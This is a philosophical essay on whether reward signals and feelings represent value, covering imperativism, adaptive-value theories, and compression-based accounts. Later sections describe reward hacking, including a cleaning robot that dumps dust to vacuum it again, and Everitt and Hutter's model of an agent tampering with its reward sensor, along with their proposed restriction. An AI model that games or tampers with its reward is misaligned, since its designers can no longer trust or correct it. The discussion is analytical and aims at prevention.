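De Font-Reaulx's definition requires one kind of state, whether in the orbitofrontal cortex or elsewhere, that both estimates basic value and moves the agent in proportion to the estimate. In an actor-critic system, separate parts do these two jobs. The critic estimates value, while the actor chooses between actions using strengths that aren't estimates of anything. The actor can have no tendency to choose an action that would bring as much juice as the one it chooses most. If human brains worked entirely this way, basic value as de Font-Reaulx defines it wouldn't help explain what people do. The evidence so far suggests that brains at least sometimes compute values on something like a common scale, though probably not for every choice.

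### Commands instead of estimates

A quantity that moves an agent in proportion to its size still might not be an estimate. Imperativists hold that valence, the positive or negative side of a feeling, is a command. Unlike the statement "The door is open," the command "Open the door!" is neither true nor false, and a listener can only carry it out or fail to. Accepting the statement means forming a belief, while accepting the command means becoming motivated to act.

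Commands can also differ in strength, as they must if imperativism is to explain why some pains are worse than others. Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, measures a command's strength by how much its recipient should sacrifice to carry it out. "Hold the line at any cost!" is stronger than "Hold the line unless most of you would die!", even though soldiers carry out both by holding the line. An agent can use a scale of strengths to choose between options, just as it can use a scale of values. So even if a brain scan found a perfect common scale, it wouldn't show whether the scale measured value or the strength of commands.

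Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward proposed a reflexive version of imperativism in 2019. On their view, an unpleasant experience has the content "less of me!" and a pleasant one "more of me!", where "me" means experiences of that type. In *Beyond good and bad* (2020), Barlassina defends this view against evaluativism, which holds that an unpleasant experience represents something as bad. He imagines a general and a saint who have saved a village from bandits. Both feel proud, and their pride represents what they did as good. The general enjoys the feeling, but the saint finds it unpleasant because she thinks a servant of God should be humble. Barlassina argues that her pride should be pleasant too if pleasantness consists in representing something as good.

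Another of his characters wakes up miserable for no reason. Nothing in his life seems bad to him, so his misery doesn't seem to represent anything as bad. In Barlassina's short essay *Valence*, someone who has eaten a hot pepper rushes to the fridge for milk, knowing that the pepper has done no damage. If the burning only represented damage, she could disregard it.

Carruthers, in *On Valence*, replies that a person can evaluate several things at once. The saint's deeds seem good to her, but being proud of them seems bad. A depressed man looks at a blue sky, feels none of the usual pleasure, and finds its absence bad in itself. Barlassina had anticipated the reply about the saint and objects that she would then have mixed feelings, whereas she feels no pleasure at all. This is hard to check because the saint is hypothetical. Each of Carruthers's replies is plausible, but together they make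 evaluativism so flexible that it is difficult to think of a feeling it couldn't explain. They would be more convincing with separate evidence that people make these extra evaluations.

Kauppinen raises objections to evaluativism that don't depend on such cases. He asks what makes a state without concepts a representation of goodness in particular. It isn't enough that the state leads people to judge things good, since someone might be disposed to think blue things good without blue looking good to her. Nor is it enough that the state occurs when good things are present. He also doubts that a mere representation could move anyone, since it seems possible to register that something is bad and not care.

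People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, report pain but don't find it unpleasant or try to avoid it, apparently because they no longer care what happens to their bodies. Kauppinen argues that if unpleasantness were simply a representation of badness, this indifference shouldn't remove it.

His own explanation is that unpleasant experiences have two connected contents. When someone twists her ankle, the pain represents the ankle as damaged and commands her to make sure it isn't, by protecting it. The command has authority over her because she has a standing concern for her body. Someone without that concern could still sense the damage, but the command would have no authority, so the pain wouldn't be unpleasant.

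Kauppinen and Barlassina disagree about what the commands are directed at. Barlassina points out that people with a twisted ankle want the pain to stop, and commands about the ankle don't explain that. Kauppinen answers that they are also displeased at being in pain, and that they take painkillers because of this second feeling. He thinks grief counts against the reflexive view, because a widow wants her husband back, and a pill that ended her grief wouldn't give her that.

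If the awe Kurt feels at a shrine has the content "more of me!", as the reflexive view holds, it gives him a reason to seek awe, which he could also find at a concert, rather than holiness. Carruthers objects that if all decisions depend on valence, the reflexive view implies that everyone is a hedonist. But Barlassina thinks that most motivation to change the world doesn't come from valence, so Kurt could want holiness independently of how it feels. On Kauppinen's view, a feeling can be about the shrine itself, which fits Kurt's pursuit of holiness better.

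### Signals that inform and command

Carruthers also objects to "less of me!" on more empirical grounds. Horrible accidents attract people's attention, but an experience that commanded them to have less of it should make them look away. He would also expect to find commands in the brain regions that plan and control action, but signals of valence mostly occur elsewhere. The objection about location is weak, because a command can originate far from where it is carried out. The accident is more of a problem, although an imperativist could say that curiosity gives the opposite command.

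His main reply is that a signal can inform and command at once. Ruth Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations. When a parent shouts "Dinner!" up the stairs, the children learn that dinner is ready and that they should come down. If there is no dinner, the shout is false, even if they come. Carruthers argues that valence carries information about adaptive value and that its role in learning and choice depends on this information. He concludes that imperativists must accept that valence informs. They then have to show that also calling it a command explains anything more.

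The test that the magnetosomes failed also applies to commands. Saying that magnetosomes command the bacterium to swim down adds as little as saying that they represent safety. Imperativists can reply that commands explain why feelings move people at all. Carruthers thinks that valence moves people by influencing their decisions, and he admits that this role gives neither side a strong advantage.

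Kauppinen accepts that unpleasant experiences carry information, but he thinks it is about a damaged ankle or an approaching bear, not about badness. Evaluation comes later, through how commands make things look. A soldier who accepts an order to load his gun sees it as something to be loaded. Similarly, Kauppinen suggests, fear's command to flee makes the bear look like something to flee from. This appearance isn't itself a command and can presumably be misleading. So even if valence has no accuracy conditions, the way things look to a frightened person may have them, and we can still ask what would make that appearance correct.

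De Font-Reaulx could avoid value realism simply by adopting a purely imperative theory, on which value representations are only commands. Kurt's figures of 8, 5 and 0 would then be the strengths of three commands. Commands can't be inaccurate, so nothing would have to be holy, or good, to make them accurate. Whether Kurt had any reason to obey them would be a separate question.

But he would have to give up the idea that reward is evidence. There can be evidence that holding the line is wise, but not that "Hold the line!" is true. The calorie label might still weaken the woman's urge to eat the doughnut, but it wouldn't be correcting a mistake, because an urge of this kind can't be mistaken. Someone wireheading could still stop if something else moved her more strongly, but not because she had dismissed the signal as misleading evidence. His proofs that agents can learn the correct values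 would be irrelevant, since no strength of command would be correct.

De Font-Reaulx could allow the reward signals themselves to be commands. An order to retreat is evidence of danger if officers usually know where the enemy is, and an agent could treat its urges as evidence in the same way. On his view, reward signals need no more content than the pattern of light on a retina. But he has to hold that the value representations they update are estimates. These could be commands too, which would help explain why they move us, but they would still have to carry information about how much basic value an option will bring, and not only about things like ankles and bears.

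## Adaptive value as the measure of accuracy

If value representations carry information, a biologist might be able to find out what it is about. Carruthers thinks it is about adaptive value, which is what a thing or event contributes to an organism's survival and reproduction. On his view, pleasure represents adaptive value and displeasure represents adaptive disvalue. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"*, a short piece about his own book, Carruthers (2024) holds that values aren't part of the natural world, so it seems that nothing could represent them correctly or incorrectly. This problem disappears if the values represented are contributions to inclusive fitness, roughly an organism's prospects of passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry.

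De Font-Reaulx could use this to answer the question he leaves open. The mouse's estimates, and perhaps the nun's, could be right or wrong even if there are no facts about goodness.

### How feelings get accuracy conditions

Carruthers's argument starts with appraisal, the fast and often unconscious process by which a mind evaluates something it perceives, remembers or imagines. When someone meets a bear, an appraisal speeds up her heart, prepares her legs to run and makes the experience unpleasant, but valence is only the unpleasantness.

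He then argues that appraisals generally respond to things that affected our ancestors' fitness, or to things that tend to go with them. A pleasant feeling therefore indicates that something is, on balance, good for fitness. Natural selection has fixed our response to some things, such as food when we are hungry, injury, and signs that other people admire or despise us, and we learn to respond to others. For example, someone who wakes up vomiting after a chicken salad may be unable to bear the thought of chicken for weeks, because her mind has searched her memory for the likely cause.

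This also explains why brains rely on valence. Suppose some mice enjoy only nourishing fruit, while others enjoy poisonous berries just as much as the fruit. Choosing food by how pleasant it is helps the first group but kills many of the second. Carruthers argues that valence came to guide decisions, learning and attention because it carried information about adaptive value.

Carrying information isn't enough to give a state accuracy conditions, since the car in the neighbour's driveway carries information but has no accuracy conditions. Teleosemantic theories try to explain accuracy conditions by deriving what a state represents from its function. For Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can fail to perform that function. Ruth Millikan looks instead at what the systems that use a state need from it. Nicholas Shea asks which information explains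 how the state's role became stable. Carruthers thinks that on any workable theory of this kind, valence represents adaptive value. A pleasant taste is then accurate if the food would help the eater's fitness as much as the pleasure indicates.

Kozuch (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)* and says more about the strength of feelings. An animal that found every scratch agonising wouldn't crawl through a thicket to reach a meal it badly needed. Selection therefore favours animals whose feelings match the average effect of each type of event on fitness, in strength as well as direction. If one mating in fifty produces offspring, and those offspring are worth 100 units of fitness, a mating is worth 2 units on average. A pleasure of strength 2 is then accurate about matings in general, even though most produce no offspring.

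Pleasure in sweetness carries information about sugar and the energy it supplies as well as about fitness, so it isn't obvious why pleasure should represent fitness in particular. But valence also attaches to warmth, company and sex, and Carruthers (2018) argues in *Valence and Value* that it is a single natural kind that seems to help motivate every sort of intentional action. If valence lets an animal weigh honey against bee stings, it should represent something that honey and stings have in common, and an effect on fitness is a good candidate. The argument is a little weaker now that Carruthers thinks largely separate brain networks process pleasure and displeasure, though the brain can compare the two directly.

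Kozuch gives a similar reason for rejecting Brian Cutter and Michael Tye's proposal that these feelings represent harm or benefit to the body. Social exclusion hurts without directly damaging the body, and an orgasm is far more pleasant than its modest health benefits would explain. Both make sense if feelings represent effects on reproduction.

Kozuch argues that an animal's motivational system uses its feelings to adjust its behaviour, and can do this properly only if they vary with fitness. Nothing in a giraffe uses its neck in this way. This is Kozuch's reply to a sceptic who might object that giraffes have long necks because long necks were good for fitness, but a neck doesn't represent anything.

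This reply deals with necks, but the magnetosomes that steer bacteria are harder to exclude. Selection kept them because they pointed towards water in which the bacteria could live, and the bacteria depend on them to get there. If that is enough for representation, magnetosomes represent safe water. Schroeter and colleagues would ask whether we lose any explanation by leaving fitness out. Information about fitness helps to explain why brains have valence at all, but we may not need to mention fitness to explain how a brain uses valence today, because the brain responds only to tastes, smells and other cues.

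### Fitness without the concept of fitness

Someone who enjoys a strawberry usually isn't thinking about her genes, and Carruthers accepts that valence doesn't represent adaptive value "as such". He compares valence to our sense of approximate number. An animal can see that one bush has more berries than another without having the concept of a number, and it can likewise find one berry better than another without having the concept of goodness, let alone fitness.

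Murat Aydede and Matthew Fulkerson object to Cutter and Tye's account on the grounds that people can recognise pain without having the concept of harm, whereas it is hard to imagine someone recognising an experience of red without any idea of red. Kozuch, whose own theory faces the same objection, replies that it demands too much. The colour red may consist in a tendency to reflect certain wavelengths of light, but people recognised red long before anyone knew about wavelengths. Fitness is meant to be the underlying nature of what feelings represent, as H₂O is the underlying nature of water.

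Carruthers uses the same distinction to answer another objection. Barlassina and Hayward describe a trainee doctor and an expert who look at the same injury. Both see that it is bad, but only the trainee finds it unpleasant. They conclude that unpleasantness can't just be a matter of representing something as bad. Carruthers replies that both doctors apply the concept of badness, while only the trainee also has the more primitive, non-conceptual representation. If that representation is about fitness, the expert's calm may be the more accurate response, since a stranger's wound has little effect on her own fitness.

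*The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* raises a more difficult problem, though its target is Jesse Prinz's theory of emotions. It argues that how an emotion feels is naturally connected to the value it represents, and that Prinz makes this connection arbitrary. Carruthers's theory might do so too. If history alone determines what a feeling represents, a different history could have made agony represent something good for an animal. Carruthers could reply that a state is agony partly because of what it does, so a state that drew animals towards its causes wouldn't be agony. This is plausible, but it means that a feeling's present role helps determine what it represents, which he attributes to its history.

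*Affective Representation and Affective Attitudes* questions the comparison between feeling and perception. It argues that the two differ in ways that suggest feeling involves a distinctive kind of representation, which depends on the attitude a person takes.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that a desire can be correct or incorrect, just as a belief can. Philosophers usually deny this, saying that a belief should fit the world, whereas a desire, such as the hope for rain, is for the world to fit it. On Carruthers's account, when someone imagines eating a cake, her mind responds with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents eating it. That representation is her desire, and it can be correct or incorrect because the pleasure represents adaptive value. He makes an exception for the automatic urge to reach for the cake and for the intention she forms if she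 decides to eat it, because both aim to change the world.

A desire can then be satisfied and still be incorrect. If the cake is bad for her, eating it satisfies her desire but doesn't make her right to have wanted it so much. Evidentialism requires states like this, which motivate an agent and can also be mistaken.

### Facts about fitness and reasons to act

A meal's effect on an animal's chances of reproducing doesn't depend on how good it tastes or on anyone's opinion of it. Kozuch calls effects on fitness objective because we can describe them without mentioning the feelings they cause. Value representations would therefore have a mind-independent standard of accuracy, which might have seemed to require value realism.

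But adaptive value is not a normative property. A man could probably have many more descendants by donating sperm wherever he could. If contributions to fitness counted in favour of actions, he would have a strong reason to do so, but hardly anyone thinks he does. Carruthers's theory requires only facts about how many children he would have, and a realist and an error theorist could agree on those while disagreeing about whether anything is good.

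People don't seem to aim at fitness either. An essay on the website Read the Sequences calls organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce and important food. People still have that taste, although food is now plentiful in rich countries. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving.

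This makes it hard to combine Carruthers's theory with de Font-Reaulx's. If basic value is adaptive value, people who learn that an activity does nothing for their fitness should want it less, as the woman wanted the doughnut less after reading the label. Yet biologists who know why sex evolved to be pleasant still use contraception. They might be like people who still see an optical illusion after they understand it, except that those people no longer believe what they see, whereas few biologists conclude that sex is worthwhile only if it leads to a child.

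Perhaps feelings carry information about adaptive value, but people aim at something else. Carruthers can accept this more easily than de Font-Reaulx can. Carruthers defends the possibility of altruism on the grounds that someone may save a stranger's life because doing so strikes her as valuable in itself, without needing to care about her genes. De Font-Reaulx, however, wants value representations to be about the same quantity that the agent pursues.

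### When reward and fitness come apart

Kozuch admits that feelings often fail to match fitness. Vaccinations hurt although they protect us, and a migraine can feel like a serious head injury. He thinks the migraine misrepresents what is happening, and that vaccines are too recent for selection to have made them pleasant. Selection also has to work with the designs available, and the environment keeps changing. So a theory of this kind can allow for many errors, as long as it classifies the right feelings as errors.

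A hungry person who drinks a diet cola enjoys its sweetness but gets no calories. The theory implies that her pleasure overestimates the drink's value. This is believable, since we naturally say that sweeteners fool the tongue. She may even be able to discover the mistake. Carruthers notes that sugar and fat also produce unconscious reward signals from the gut, and a drink without calories shouldn't produce those.

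An ordinary cola is a better test of what her pleasure represents. If it represents energy, it is accurate, because the drink is full of sugar, but if it represents fitness, it may be badly wrong for someone who already eats too much. Carruthers has to say that it is wrong. That would give de Font-Reaulx a reason for his claim, which he only stipulated, that an agent whose signals respond to sugar could have healthy eating as its target. But that reason is only as strong as the case that pleasure represents fitness rather than energy.

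Heroin causes intense pleasure and does great damage, so on this theory the pleasure is a serious error. This too is credible, and it agrees with de Font-Reaulx's view of wireheading. But some addicts are strongly motivated to take a drug that they find unpleasant. Carruthers explains motivation without pleasure as a direct urge to act, and urges can't be inaccurate. Such an addict would be making no mistake about value, even if the drug controlled her life. That may be right about someone who hates what she is taking. On de Font-Reaulx's definition, though, a state that moves an agent in proportion to its strength looks like a value representation, so he would probably have to say that her craving represents the drug as more valuable than it is.

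Contraception raises another problem for Kozuch's averages, because they depend on which type of event we average over. If we average over all sex, the pleasure of a couple using contraception seems accurate, because most sex doesn't lead to conception anyway. But we could also average over only sex with contraception. In the earlier example, a mating was worth 2 units of fitness on average. If a contraceptive prevents 99 in 100 conceptions, the average falls to 0.02, ignoring any benefit from keeping the couple together. A pleasure of strength 2 is either exactly right or a hundred times too strong, depending on the type, and the couple's experience gives us no basis for choosing between them.

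Carruthers, in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, describes valuable things as those apt to contribute to fitness "at least in ancestral conditions". By that standard, the couple's pleasure is accurate. But so is the pleasure of drinking sugary cola, since sweet food was nearly always worth having when food was scarce. The pleasure of drinking diet cola might also be accurate, because things that tasted sweet usually contained sugar. The theory was attractive because it counted such pleasures as errors, and under this standard it would no longer do so.

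He could instead let the past determine what pleasure represents, and the present determine whether it is accurate. Teleosemantic theories usually treat a frog that snaps at a lead pellet this way. Most small dark moving things were food in the past, but the pellet is not, so the frog makes a mistake. The couple would also be making a mistake, but they know all the relevant facts and have no wish to correct it. It is easy to believe that their pleasure is a poor guide to reproduction, but much harder to believe that they are wrong about what is worth doing.

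The theory also implies that a mother who gives a kidney to her adopted daughter overvalues doing so. Assuming that they aren't relatives, the operation puts the mother at risk without helping anyone who shares her genes. If she had given the kidney to a biological child, her feelings might have been accurate. Suppose another mother gives a kidney to a daughter she believes is biologically hers, then learns that the hospital gave her the wrong baby twenty years ago. She might be shocked, but she would be unlikely to conclude that she had loved the girl too much. We could say that caring for a child in one's own home was good for fitness on average, because most such children were relatives. That would make her love accurate, but only because we had again chosen a type of event that gives the result we want.

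Kurt's donations and pilgrimages seem bad for his fitness, but Carruthers offers an explanation of how people come to enjoy such things. He points out that beliefs about value easily change how things feel. People enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive, and clean air smells unpleasant to someone who expects body odour. This is puzzling if feelings track fitness as vision tracks distance, because beliefs have little effect on what we see. Carruthers suggests that our ancestors needed to acquire their tribe's values quickly, because anyone who didn't share its tastes or follow its norms risked ridicule, exclusion and the loss of potential mates.

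Kurt's pleasure in pilgrimages might therefore be accurate in a devout village, where people admire him for them, and inaccurate in a city where people find him odd. Kurt wouldn't judge his mistakes this way. If he learned that the saint's bone came from a butcher, he would stay at home and forgo his neighbours' admiration. By the standard of fitness, he might be replacing an accurate estimate with an inaccurate one, and his original estimate would be no more accurate if the shrine really were holy.

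Carruthers could say that Kurt's belief that the shrine is holy is false if nothing is holy, but that his feelings about the shrine are accurate if going there helps his fitness. This is coherent, but it means that Kurt's value representations estimate adaptive value, like everyone else's, and that holiness isn't his basic value. Sripada and Stich argue in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions* that the values on which people's emotions depend will often be maladaptive. If they are right, Carruthers's theory implies that people misrepresent the value of many of the things they care about most.

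### Agents without an evolutionary history

The survival of ancestors does not explain why an artificial agent has its reward signals. If its value representations can be accurate, the designer's purpose or the training process might have to set the standard of accuracy in place of evolution.

Suppose a cleaning robot receives 1 unit of reward for each gram of dust it picks up. It could earn 2 units by cleaning the next room, but it discovers that it can earn 5 by emptying its bag onto the carpet and vacuuming up the dust again. After training, it expects 5 units from emptying the bag.

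Krude (2025), in *Valuation*, discusses a simpler machine, an automatic watering system for plants. It releases water to keep the soil moist, and someone installed it to keep the plants alive. Krude takes the reason for installing it to be its final goal. If the same holds for the robot, whose designer wanted clean floors, its estimate of 5 is much too high, as most people would probably agree. But this standard, like the meaning of a red flag on a beach, depends on other people, and Schroeter and colleagues rule out such dependence. People's purposes for the robot can also conflict. If the manufacturer wanted it to wear out its filters, emptying the bag might serve that purpose well.

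Judging the estimates by the training process leads to the opposite conclusion. In conventional reinforcement learning, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes, reward is a fixed function of the environment. Training shaped the robot's estimates to predict that reward, and they guide its actions because they predict it. By Shea's standard, they represent future reward, so 5 is correct regardless of what anyone thinks of the carpet. But on this account the robot's reward signals aren't evidence of anything beyond reward, so evidentialism would be false of this robot.

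Two processes have shaped what animals value. Learning fits an animal's expectations to its reward signals, and natural selection has fitted those signals, imperfectly, to fitness. The robot's training corresponds only to learning, so any counterpart to natural selection must lie in the origin of its reward function. Suppose an automated search tried thousands of reward functions and kept the one whose robots left the cleanest floors. Cleanliness would then have played the part of fitness, and picking up dust could count as evidence of it. The estimate of 5 would be a mistake because of how the search selected the reward function. If a programmer wrote the function instead, only the programmer's purpose would connect it with clean floors.

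If representation requires natural selection among living things, the robot's estimates are neither accurate nor inaccurate. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman would snatch his hand away from a hot stove as quickly as anyone else. But if only an evolutionary history can give pain its content, his pain would represent nothing, at least at first. Many philosophers regard this as a reason to doubt theories that require such a history.

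## Value as something the agent's own mind supplies

Swampman has no ancestors, but he would soon have a record of what had pleased and displeased him. If value representations are about a pattern in such a record, his could be as accurate as anyone's. John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a theory of this kind in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, the sequel to their essay on reward as evidence. They ask what people are estimating when they estimate their own values, since nothing outside the mind seems to fit.

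### A pattern in the reward signals

Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television that shows a strange object, which they call a squirgle. A one-off computer program drew the pictures, so no squirgle exists outside them. A viewer can still recognise the squirgle when it reappears, expect a shiny spot to stay where it was, and notice a scratch she had missed. Readers learn about Harry Potter in much the same way, although he doesn't exist.

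On this view, the squirgle is real to exactly the extent that mentioning it shortens a description of the pictures. Without this idea, someone would need far more words to describe what the television showed and would find it harder to predict the next picture. For values, the reward signals in a person's brain correspond to the pictures. Her values are real to the extent that we can describe those signals compactly as the products of one consistent valuation.

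We can measure compactness in bits. Suppose someone eats 1,000 meals, half of them sweet and half bitter, and gets a good signal after half of them and a bad one after the rest. Recording the signals one by one takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose the rule "sweet is good, bitter is bad" correctly predicts the signal for 90 per cent of the sweet meals and 90 per cent of the bitter ones. Recording where the rule fails takes about 0.469 bits per meal, or 469 in all. If the rule takes 20 bits to state, the total is 489. If the rule were right only half the time, recording its failures would take 1,000 bits, and the total would be 1,020.

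Human reward signals might be like the second case. Wentworth and Lorell accept that if no valuation compresses the signals well, a sceptic is right to say that people's estimates of their values aren't estimates of anything, but they offer no measurements. People's tastes are regular enough that some valuation probably does better than none, but it is less clear that a single one could cover both food and friendship.

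The same test separates a change in someone's values from a change in her beliefs about them. If one squirgle turns into another, the shortest description of the pictures mentions two. If the viewer notices a feathery patch that was also in the earlier pictures, there is still only one squirgle, and she has learned something about it. Wentworth and Lorell think ageing and pregnancy can change people's values, because both change the signals for a long time. But someone who thinks he wants power, and then finds he is too squeamish to trample on others to get it, may have discovered something that was true of him all along.

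In the meals example, suppose the woman's tastes reverse after the first 500 meals. A single rule would then be right half the time, and the description would total 1,020 bits. Describing her values as having changed requires two rules at 20 bits each and 10 bits for the date of the change, but it reduces the total to about 519 bits.

Televisions also break, so if half the screen turns blue, the viewer will blame the television. She knows that televisions fail in this way, and she has never seen a squirgle turn into a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell discount a drug rush for the same reason. Drugs are known to interfere with reward signals, so interference is a more likely explanation of the rush than a sudden change in what the person values.

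### Value reinforcement learning

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains an earlier, idealised version of their theory. Everitt and Hutter wanted to design a machine that would learn its goals from rewards without tampering with the rewards. A clever enough agent that gets 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing might alter its sensor to always read 1.

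In their model, a person observes the state of the world, s, and gives the agent a reward according to a utility function the agent doesn't know. The agent sees only what its sensor reports. It has a credence C(u) in each candidate utility function u. When it receives a reward r in state s, it updates by Bayes' rule, which here rules out every candidate that assigns s a different reward. It then uses its new credences to judge how good s is.

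Treating reward as evidence in this way doesn't stop the agent from tampering. Suppose it can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. It is two-thirds confident that losing is worth −1, one-third confident that losing is worth 1, and certain that the neutral position is worth 0. If it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1, the only hypothesis that fits the reading is that losing is worth 1. It will then be certain that it has achieved something worth 1, so it prefers this plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always ranks its actions the same way an ordinary reward maximiser would.

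Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state that might result from an action, the agent makes two predictions: what its sensor will report, and what reward the state deserves according to its credences about utility. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. In the example, the agent is certain that the altered sensor will read 1, but its credence that losing deserves a 1 is only one-third, so it may not carry out its plan. It may lose honestly, but that is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it chooses the neutral position. Under this restriction, the value of an action a reduces to

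V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to s, and the sum runs over all states and candidates. The reward signal has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it.

The agent can still learn from what it observes. Everitt and Hutter point out that deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether there is milk in it, but seeing milk there should. Tampering is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

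Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which its sensor worked. The proof covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. The designer must also ensure that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably.

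Everitt and Hutter's result complicates de Font-Reaulx's claim that a rational evidentialist agent wouldn't wirehead. The unrestricted agent treats reward as evidence but tampers anyway, because it believes the altered reading. An agent that knew how each action would affect its sensor could discount the reading, as he assumes. Everitt and Hutter agree that this would probably solve the problem, but they fear that such an agent is too hard to build in most cases. So an agent that treats reward as evidence will avoid wireheading only if it also knows enough about where its signals come from.

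The machine's rewards are evidence of someone else's utility function. No one gives rewards to a human brain in this way, so Wentworth and Lorell have to find the values within the rewards.

### Features of the map

Steven Byrnes also thinks that the mind supplies value, but he starts from how the brain selects thoughts. He uses "valence" more narrowly than Carruthers does, for a signal that keeps a thought in mind or drives it out. If the thought of opening the window has positive valence, the person will probably get up and open it. If the valence is negative, another thought takes its place. In the *Introduction* to his series on valence, Byrnes distinguishes this signal from pleasure. Someone who is cold may be motivated to go upstairs for a sweater without enjoying the stairs. The signal belongs to thoughts rather than actions, so the gym can appeal to someone while she thinks about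 her New Year's resolution and put her off when she remembers the noise.

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes explains why value seems to belong to things. He likes the moon, and his brain has learned to raise the valence of any thought that involves it. Because he notices the moon's coolness whenever he sees or imagines the moon, he is inclined to mistake this feature of his mental map for a feature of the moon itself. He compares this to the illusion that a refrigerator light is always on.

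The idea goes back at least to Hume, who wrote in 1751 that reason discovers objects as they really are, whereas taste is always "gilding or staining" them with colours borrowed from feeling. Philosophers call this projection. If liking the moon represents the moon itself as cool, and the moon has no such property, the representation is always wrong. But perhaps a feeling doesn't represent anything in its object. A passage in Liberty Fund's *David Hume on the Perception of Beauty* says that a thousand different feelings about one object can all be right, because each only marks a relation between the object and a mind. Hume still thought some people were better judges than others, just as a healthy person judges flavours better than someone with a fever.

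Byrnes suspects that this illusion makes moral realism more attractive than it should be, but apologises for explaining his opponents' mistake instead of arguing that it is one. He is right to apologise, because explaining how the brain makes value seem to be out in the world doesn't show that it isn't there. The brain also has to do a lot of work to make distance seem to be out in the world, and a hut can still really be three kilometres away.

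His better argument concerns the origins of valence. He traces all valence to innate drives, such as hunger and compassion, and to learning, which passes valence from one thought to another. He sees no reason why this process should lead people to a moral truth that doesn't depend on human drives, or why it should ever settle. It differs from mathematics, where the axioms determine what anyone can prove, because when someone comes to like a certain way of thinking about her values, this changes how she thinks about them later. She might have reached different values if she had considered the same questions in a different order, and people whose drives differ in strength will probably reach different values anyway.

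In Byrnes's theory, there is little that valence can be right or wrong about. The brain uses the valence of earlier thoughts to guess what valence a new thought should have. If an innate drive then responds, as when a hungry person starts to eat, the guess may prove wrong. Otherwise the guess determines the valence, which Byrnes calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Such a guess can't be mistaken when it is made. Wentworth and Lorell, by contrast, can say that it conflicts with years of reward signals.

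### Rats that had never liked salt

An experiment on rats is evidence against the idea that animals learn what is valuable only from past rewards. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a cage where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then released a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third before nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

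After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that create a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the levers came out again, at first with no liquid. As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, while their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. When they tasted the salt solution later that day, they mostly reacted as rats do when they enjoy a taste. Once their salt levels had recovered, the lever became partly repulsive again, although they hadn't tasted such a strong solution since.

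The rats' brains seem to have made the lever attractive by combining a memory of the salty taste with the current state of their bodies. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the attraction can't have come from the lever's learned value, because the rats had only ever found the salt disgusting. A simple temporal-difference learner would have had to taste the salt while in its new bodily state before the lever attracted it.

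A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* objects, citing these rats. By Wentworth and Lorell's test, the rats' values seem to have changed from disliking salt to liking it. The commenter finds it more illuminating to say that the rats valued homeostasis, the body's internal balance, all along. The reply is that the test favours whichever description is shorter. A valuation that mentions the body's salt level is more complicated than "salt is bad", but it need only be stated once, whereas each change of values must be recorded separately. If a rat often runs short of salt, the single valuation gives the shorter description. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* lends the single valuation some support by modelling salt appetite with one function that tracks how far the body is from balance. For a rat that runs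 short only once in its life, the two descriptions might be equally long, and there would then be no fact about whether its values had changed.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes compares this result with an older one from Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When later tested thirsty instead of hungry, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever. Byrnes thinks innate circuits make salt attractive to an animal that lacks it, but respond mainly to what the rest of the brain expects to happen almost immediately. In the salt experiment, the salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

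If rats value homeostasis, the thirsty ones underestimated how good the sugar water would be for them. Wentworth and Lorell can call this a mistake, since drinking the sugar water would have brought strong reward signals. The salt-deprived rats correctly valued salt before they had received any favourable signals from it. An evidentialist can explain this by saying that rats are born assuming that salt is worth more when the body lacks it, since every Bayesian learner has to start with some assumptions. So the experiment counts against the simplest learning rule, not against treating reward as evidence. It does show that some of a rat's wants can arise independently of the rewards it has received.

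### Drugs and upbringing

Another commenter points out that some drug users say they love the drug and don't think it is interfering with their reward signals. The commenter thinks this depends on how someone feels about the idea of herself pursuing the drug. If she dislikes the idea, she will regard the rush as an intrusion, and if she likes it, she will count the drug among the things she values. Similarly, someone whose allergy pill makes him tired may resent the tiredness for an hour and then decide that he wants to sleep. If this is right, people discount a signal because of what they already value, so they can't find out what they value by judging which signals to discount.

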